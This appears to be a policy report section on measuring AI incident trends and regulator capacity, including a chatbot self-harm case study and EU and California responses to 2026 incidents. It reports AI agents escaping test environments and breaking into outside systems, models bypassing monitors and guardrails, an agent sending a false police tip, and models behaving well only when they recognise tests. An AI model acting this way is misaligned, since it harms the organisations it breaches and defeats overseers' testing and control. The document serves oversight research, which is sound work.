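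The analyst then estimates the amount of harm and the amount of exposure in each of two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the two trends together determine the category.

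| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A case is "unclassifiable" when the evidence is not enough to establish both trends. The category describes only the direction of change. A harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, if use increases faster than the systems improve.

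#### Chatbots and self-harm

In the paper's main case study, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots mishandled about 4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. Nobody publishes that number, so they constructed it in stages.

Weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, according to an estimate based on ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this percentage to users of all chatbots gave an estimate of the number of relevant conversations.

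They then multiplied by the share that chatbots handled badly, which they inferred from OpenAI's tests of its own models. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Badly handled conversations (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
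| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm rose, but harm per conversation fell to about 56% of its former level, so the case counts as mitigating. The paper prints the last ratio as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its conclusion is right.

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They ran many simulations with values from these ranges and gave 58.6% weight to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the simulations disagree about a trend's direction, so these weights are not simple frequencies. Before that adjustment, harm per conversation would fall in about 82% of simulations and rise in about 14% under the same assumptions.

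The simulations treat harm and exposure as independent, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's failure rate. If there were really 20 million relevant conversations in 2025, the harm estimate would rise too, and the share handled badly would stay at 33%. The whole improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's test results.

Those results are a weak proxy for what happened to users. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, which may produce more failures than ordinary ones. It published no results for models older than GPT-4o. Models can also perform worse as conversations get longer. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so its figures covered a shrinking part of the market. Companion chatbots popular with teenagers may behave quite differently.

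It is more certain that the failure rate fell than how much it fell. Suppose other companies' chatbots handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and still failed 60% of the time. The overall failure rate would still have fallen from 60% in 2024 to about 44%. This assumes that OpenAI's tests reflect real improvements in its products.

### When trends survive incomplete reporting

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. The arithmetic is correct. If developers report 20% of incidents every year and incidents rise from 20 to 40, reports rise from four to eight. The count doubles, as it should, even though it is far too low in both years.

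If the reporting share changes, the error multiplies the trend:

change in count = change in incidents × change in the share reported

Changes in reporting distort counts most when only a small share of incidents is reported. If the number of incidents stays the same but the share reported rises from 5% to 10%, the count doubles. A rise from 85% to 90% increases the count by only 6%. US hospitals reported about 9% of incidents to their states. If AI developers report a similar share, a modest improvement in reporting could look like a large increase in incidents.

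News coverage does not seem to capture a stable share of incidents. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's monthly count of self-driving car incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California. If the news had captured a constant share of collisions, the two series should have moved together. Their correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for a two-month delay raised it to 0.20. The database had no incidents for 54% of months, although California received at least one collision report every month.

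This test makes the database look a little worse than it is. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, and counts that small would correlate weakly with collisions even if journalists always covered the same share. It also includes incidents outside California. Still, a reader who had only the news data could not have worked out the trend in reported collisions.

The biases in unofficial data can also change over time in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI brings more incidents into the database, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Analysts cannot assume that these two effects cancel out. What companies disclose also depends on how much they invest in detection and on criteria that may change.

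It is particularly unsafe to assume that detection and reporting were stable when reading official counts from 2026. Anthropic searched its old records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, so publicity improved detection. Investigations and lawsuits changed the risks of filing a report and of staying silent. By September, CalMatters was reporting growing public alarm about AI.

If California widens its reporting definition, detection and filing rates may rise at the same time. The independent testing in California's recommendations could improve detection, for instance. In a hypothetical case, the new definition covers three times as many events, detection rises from 25% to 50%, and the share of detected incidents that companies file rises from 50% to 75%. The count would grow ninefold (3 × 2 × 1.5), say from four reports to 36, with no change in how AI systems behave.

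The stable-bias argument works best over short periods at a single company. If a developer uses the same monitoring software, definition and filing policy for two months, a change in its incident rate is fairly good evidence about its systems. A comparison of the whole industry in 2026 and 2028 would probably meet none of these conditions.

### How to handle a break in series

A change in definition or procedure creates a break in series, so the counts before and after it are not comparable. In June 2025, for example, US crash-reporting rules stopped requiring reports of some driver-assistance crashes and set a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe self-driving crashes, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. ASA, a trade association for car repairers, gives the minimum as $1,000. The changes also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash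 by different companies.

Mengesha and colleagues compared self-driving crashes across this break without mentioning it. They counted 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The researchers gave 91% weight to the "mitigating" category.

The new rules may account for part of that fall. At the 2024 rate, cars driving 187 million miles would have had about 1,760 crashes, roughly 740 more than companies reported. The new rules applied for little more than half of 2025, so they would have had to eliminate most of the reports from those months to explain the entire difference. That seems unlikely, but comparing counts made under different rules doesn't justify 91% confidence.

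When a definition changes, the best way to keep counts comparable is to recount old events under the new definition. An analyst checks which of the earlier records would qualify under the new rule and compares that total with the later one. This is simple when the definition becomes narrower, because the old records already contain every event that still qualifies. For crashes, the analyst would remove those with only minor property damage and merge duplicate reports. NHTSA makes merging easier by giving reports of the same crash a shared identifier where it can match them.

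A wider definition is harder to apply to past years because nobody had to report the events it adds. Suppose that in 2028 California starts counting losses of control that injure nobody. The state could ask developers to search their 2027 records for similar events. It could also check which 2028 reports would have qualified under the old rule.

| Definition | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Old: mostly injury or catastrophe | 1 | 2 |
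| New: adds loss of control without injury | 20, after a search of old records | 30 |

The counts of 1 and 30 are not comparable because they use different definitions. Applying the new definition to both years gives a rise from 20 to 30, with a p-value of 0.20. Even that rise could be exaggerated, because developers may have deleted some 2027 logs, which would make the recount for that year too low.

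Officials can continue the old count alongside the new one so that they don't have to rely entirely on old logs. They would record whether each 2028 report also met the old definition. The old series would then remain comparable from year to year, although its numbers might be too small to learn much from.

Changes in procedure can also cause breaks in the counts. Before June 2025, NHTSA required companies to file a monthly report even when they had nothing new to report. It no longer does, so a month without a report is now harder to interpret. New categories can mislead too. The FBI's 2025 internet crime report included its first section on AI and listed about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A chart that treated the missing 2024 figure as zero would show a sudden jump in AI fraud.

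Some breaks in a series of counts matter little. If California cut its deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and companies always filed on the last permitted day, reports would arrive 13 days earlier. The first year under the new deadline would have about 4% more reports, and later years would be unaffected.

### Why small incidents may not predict catastrophes

If lawmakers lower the reporting threshold, most reports will describe minor incidents. There will be enough reports to detect trends, but the count may be of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

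Extrapolating from small losses to enormous ones is difficult. If 100 AI incidents a year each cause at least $1 million in damage, a loss of $1 billion, California's threshold for a catastrophe, is three tenfold steps larger. The expected frequency of losses of at least $1 billion depends heavily on how much rarer incidents become at each step.

| Each tenfold increase in damage makes incidents | Expected incidents of $1 billion or more |
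|---|---|
| 5 times rarer | About 8 in 10 years |
| 10 times rarer | 1 in 10 years |
| 30 times rarer | 1 in 270 years |

Records of $1 million and $10 million losses could help estimate the first step, but they could not show that the same pattern continues up to $1 billion, where there may be no incidents to count.

Small and large incidents may also have different causes. Better instructions could stop agents from wandering onto real websites during tests, and the number of incidents might fall by 90%. The risk of a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon would be unchanged, and that danger might produce no minor incidents beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm.

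As models become more capable, the number of visible incidents could fall while the danger grows. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaved well whenever it recognized a test, developers would record fewer incidents during testing, but it might be no safer in real use.

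Small incidents are more informative when they begin the way a catastrophe might. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into a software company has already overcome some of the safeguards that would have to fail before it could damage a power grid. Suppose 50 agents escape each year, one escape in ten reaches critical infrastructure, and one in a thousand of those causes a disaster. The expected number of disasters is 50 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years.

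Halving the number of escapes would halve that risk only if the other two probabilities stayed the same. If developers stopped the clumsiest agents but missed the most capable ones, the remaining 25 escapes could be more dangerous than the original 50. A count of escapes measures how often the first safeguard fails, but the risk of a disaster also depends on whether the remaining safeguards would stop the same agent.

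## What a count reveals about a government's capacity to oversee AI

Reading a low count of incident reports as successful government oversight, or a high count as failure, confuses three separate quantities. Danger is the harm that AI systems cause or could plausibly cause. Information is what officials know about dangerous events, from filings or any other source. Capacity is what officials can do with that information, which depends on their staff, skills, budget and legal powers.

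A government's capacity to oversee AI, the safety of AI systems, and what officials know can each change without the others. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. Its capacity grew that day, although AI systems were no safer than the day before and officials had learned nothing new.

In the United States, the federal center that tests AI models has stayed small while reports of uncontrolled agents have multiplied. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The think tank IFP recommended in August that Congress give the center at least $84 million a year.

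### Three ways to get zero filings

In this invented example, a year with no filings is consistent with three very different situations, and only an audit of the companies' logs could show which one occurred.

| | Safe industry | Narrow law | Blind regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious events | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Events the law covers | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Filings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What an audit would find | Nothing serious | 80 events that nobody had to report | 10 events that companies missed or withheld |

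If the industry is safe, nothing needs to change. If the law is too narrow, it needs a lower reporting threshold. If the regulator is missing incidents, it needs better monitoring or stronger enforcement.

California has at least some of the narrow-law problem. Late amendments to SB 53 limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state may also have the blind-regulator problem. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a policy brief from an advocacy group, objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

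### Too many reports for a small office

A high count can also leave officials poorly informed. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most had caused no known tangible harm. OpenAI expected its review to take months, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*.

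Suppose a government office has five analysts who each spend 1,600 hours a year on incident reports, and a full review takes 20 hours. The office can review 400 reports a year. If 600 arrive each year, the backlog after two years is 400 reports, which is a full year's work. If 10,000 arrive in a year, the analysts have 48 minutes for each one.

The usual answer to limited capacity is triage, sorting reports by urgency before reviewing them in full. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues lists triage among the choices California has to make early. It describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more serious, and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious ones.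 A small office may struggle to both gather this information and verify it, because every extension of the reporting duty adds more claims to check.

Triage can take little time. If the analysts in the example gave each of 600 reports a ten-minute first look, they would spend 100 hours, the time needed for five full reviews. Suppose 20 of the reports are serious. If the office reviewed all reports in order of arrival, it would reach about 13 of the serious ones that year. If the analysts spotted 90% of the 20 serious reports on the first look, the office could review those 18 promptly.

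Ten minutes is enough only if the reports are clear and companies rate severity in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no standard system for classifying AI incidents, which may make triage decisions hard to compare between companies or countries. California's form does not have to ask about the extent of the harm, so analysts there might have to contact the developer before rating a case.

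### How the EU handled the incidents of summer 2026

The EU's response to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is the best available example of officials knowing more than a count of filings would show. They knew about the incidents early and spent months following them up, but almost none of that work would appear in the count.

| Step in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | Adds to a count of filings? |
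|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic brief the Commission before going public | Before day 0 for OpenAI, by day 9 for Anthropic | Only if a formal report follows |
| The Commission gains powers to investigate and fine | 12 | No |
| The AI Office sends its first formal requests to AI providers | 34 or 39 | No |
| It sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents | 72 to 85 | No |
| It receives their replies | 126 | No |

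In May, the Commission still relied on companies to volunteer access to their strongest models. OpenAI had offered access to one, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without reaching an agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

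After the July incidents, outsiders could easily have thought that nothing was happening. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a small-business group, which called Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "silence". The next day, the Commission described its contacts with the companies, according to The Indian Express.

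Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents and interview employees. It also added 38 people to the AI Office, according to the Financial Express. Each request for information about a general-purpose model must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

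Even the number of requests is a poor measure of work on incidents. According to Mondaq, the requests sent to more than 30 companies in August concerned copyright and summaries of training data. A separate set covered safety and security, and the Commission has not named the recipients. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

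OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily when the AI Office sent its October requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office considered those documents insufficient. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since. Both replied on 24 November. Four months after the first briefings, officials were still establishing the number of incidents.

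The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 but could delay them until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

This record suggests that the EU was well informed compared with other governments but slow to get details. Some of the delay is excusable because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August and its legal case is contested. One official argued that the AI Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even so, officials took more than two months to send formal questions about incidents the companies had told them about in July.

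### How California learned about OpenAI's incidents

California's best-known figure, more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI during testing, came from the Attorney General's investigation. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them.

An investigation can uncover far more detail than a short reporting form, but it can start only after somebody notices a problem. The Attorney General began investigating after the Hugging Face attack was already public. Investigations also cover some companies and not others, so the figure for OpenAI does not show whether it lost control of its agents more often than competitors that the state has not sued.

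Governments have sometimes learned late about AI incidents, even when their own systems were the target. The research lab Transluce found that apparent OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website, according to Common Dreams. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government about the breach of its health database. Neither case depended on how many reports a regulator had received.

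### More useful measures than the total

An authority could publish several other figures about its work without revealing which companies filed reports. The following five are easy to calculate if officials keep a dated record of every incident they hear about, from any source.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| First-notice share | Incidents that officials first learned of from a filing, divided by all incidents they learned of |
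| Time to first review | Median days from first notice to an analyst's first severity rating, including cases still waiting |
| Follow-up share | Incidents for which officials requested more evidence or ordered a change, divided by all incidents reviewed |
| Verification share | Incidents for which someone independent of the developer examined the original logs, divided by all incidents reviewed |
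| Technical staff | Full-time staff who can interpret agent logs, per 100 reports received |

The **first-notice share** shows how much officials depend on sources other than company reports. The Commission is known to have learned of at least six incidents in 2026: the Hugging Face attack, the first three that Anthropic disclosed, the German wiki and RubyGems. If only confirmed filings count, the share is zero or one out of six, because nobody outside the Commission knows whether OpenAI reported the wiki before researchers exposed it. If private briefings also count, the share is at least four out of six. An authority would have to state whether it counts briefings when it publishes the share.

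It would also need to record tips from every channel. The EU has opened an anonymous whistleblower tool for insiders, a complaints tool for the public and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The public tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The victim of an escaped agent might therefore have to contact officials informally, and a count based on official channels would miss that tip.

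Any measure of the time to first review has to include reports still waiting, or an office with a growing backlog can look fast. Suppose analysts rated three reports after 2, 3 and 5 days, while two others have been waiting for 60 and 90 days. The median for the finished reports is 3 days, and the median for all five is 5. The authority should also publish the longest wait, since even the second median doesn't show how long the two unreviewed reports have waited.

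The dates have to be precise as well. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a shorter reporting deadline would have saved at most nine days. AI Central also says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, while another account gives the delay as one month from when the company discovered the breach. The two figures probably start from different dates. An authority could avoid this confusion by recording when each incident occurred, when the developer detected it, and when officials heard of it and first reviewed it.

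The EU would score well on follow-up for the July incidents, because it sent both companies formal requests. Verification is harder to summarize as a yes or no. GovAI notes that investigations into some of the summer's incidents produced concrete lessons, but were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions unanswered, so the authority should state what the investigators were able to examine. The number of fines would be a poor substitute for either measure. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of EU enforcement.

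**Technical staff.** A headcount is informative only if it separates people who work on incidents from everyone else. The 38 people who joined the AI Office monitor companies of all sizes, and the office also spends time on copyright and transparency rules. An office with ten lawyers and no engineers might be good at deciding whether an event was reportable but unable to check a company's explanation of why it happened.

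### Signed statements that nothing happened

A nil return is a signed statement that a company had nothing to report. It would help officials distinguish a company that searched its records and found nothing from one that never searched. If five developers each sent one every quarter, the office would receive 20 short documents a year.

A signed statement that a company knows of no incidents would add little by itself, because a company that had never searched could truthfully sign it. The statement should also specify how many transcripts the company searched, from what period, with what software, and which uses of its models it could not see. The company would have to pay for the search and accept some legal risk. Executives who had to sign might demand a better search first, which could be the main benefit. Their lawyers might also add so many qualifications that the statement would convey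 almost nothing.

### Audits of company logs

Auditors could check whether nil returns are true, but a random sample of logs can easily miss rare events. Suppose they examined 3,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's software flagged in its wider search and found no unreported incidents. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 9,200 transcripts with unreported incidents.

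Auditors might learn more by testing how well a company detects incidents. If they planted 60 realistic fake incidents in the company's logs and its monitoring software found all of them, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence that the software misses no more than about 5% of incidents like those. It could still miss new kinds of incident. Auditors could also review the events that a company had decided not to report. If there were 1,000 such events and 10 out of a random 100 were reportable, the company would have failed to report about 100 incidents.

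These audits would be expensive. The auditors would need rare technical skills and access to logs that may contain customers' private data or details of security weaknesses. GovAI recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve, so that auditors have logs to examine.

Auditors' independence is also a problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. One new California law creates a framework for independent verification organizations and another creates a registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News. The governor's panel suggests going further by licensing auditors and considering whether state officials, instead of the companies, should assign them. These changes would weaken the commercial pressure but make the system depend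 on the state's ability to judge auditors, which requires technical staff.

### Near misses as a separate tier

Mandatory near-miss reports would give officials information before anyone was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found that established high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting", according to CalMatters.

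The voluntary federal practices published in October offer a possible definition of a control incident. Hoefer explains that, under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An event does not count as a control incident if an attacker's instructions were the primary cause of the agent's behavior. Companies can report to three federal agencies, but one of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had earlier lost a third of its workforce, according to Mother Jones.

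OpenAI has proposed a narrower duty for California. It wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not the false police tip, because the model used a public form and took no confidential information.

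The main problem with a near-miss tier is the volume of reports. If a tenth of 20,000 internal incidents qualified, the five analysts in the earlier example would need five years to review them in full. Companies could instead submit monthly totals by type, with full reports only for the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest. They would first need a rule for whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

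Automated alerts alone would not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of all incidents. But employees may be reluctant to write candidly about near misses, because details that help prevent the next incident could also help someone sue. GovAI therefore recommends pilot programs that give companies some legal protection for early, honest reports.

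### Mandatory exposure data

A law could let officials calculate incident rates by requiring each developer to report every quarter how many agent runs it had, divided into internal tests, other internal use and customers' use, and how many of those runs had internet access. Companies already record much of this for billing and operations, so the reports might cost them little. They would probably object mainly that competitors could learn how fast a product was growing. Confidential filings, or published ranges such as "10 to 20 million runs", would reduce that risk.

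The number of incidents per run is easy to manipulate. If a company splits each long task into ten short runs, its rate falls by 90% even though its agents do the same work. Hours of agent activity would be a useful second measure.

Developers also cannot count every use. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. When someone runs such an agent on an open-weight model at home, no frontier developer records the run. Exposure figures from developers would therefore cover only part of the activity, and the missing part could grow.

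### When a count becomes a target

Any of these figures will become less reliable if people's budgets, bonuses or reputations depend on it. A company that promises investors fewer incidents can keep the promise by making its systems safer or by classifying more events as minor. A governor who wants to show that a law works may prefer a definition that lowers the total, and an agency seeking a larger budget may prefer one that raises it.

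Officials could manipulate the capacity measures too. They could shorten the time to first review by giving every report a quick "medium" rating, or raise the follow-up share by sending every company the same form letter. They could also raise the first-notice share by ignoring outsiders. If officials learn of 20 incidents, 6 of them first from filings, the share is 30%. If they stop recording ten of the tips from journalists and researchers, the share rises to 60%, although they now know of only half as many incidents.

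Publishing the measures together makes this harder, because the total number of known incidents would visibly fall from 20 to 10. An outside body, such as a state auditor, could also recalculate the figures from a random sample of case files. That costs money and requires access to confidential reports, but checking 50 files a year would take far less work than reviewing every incident again.
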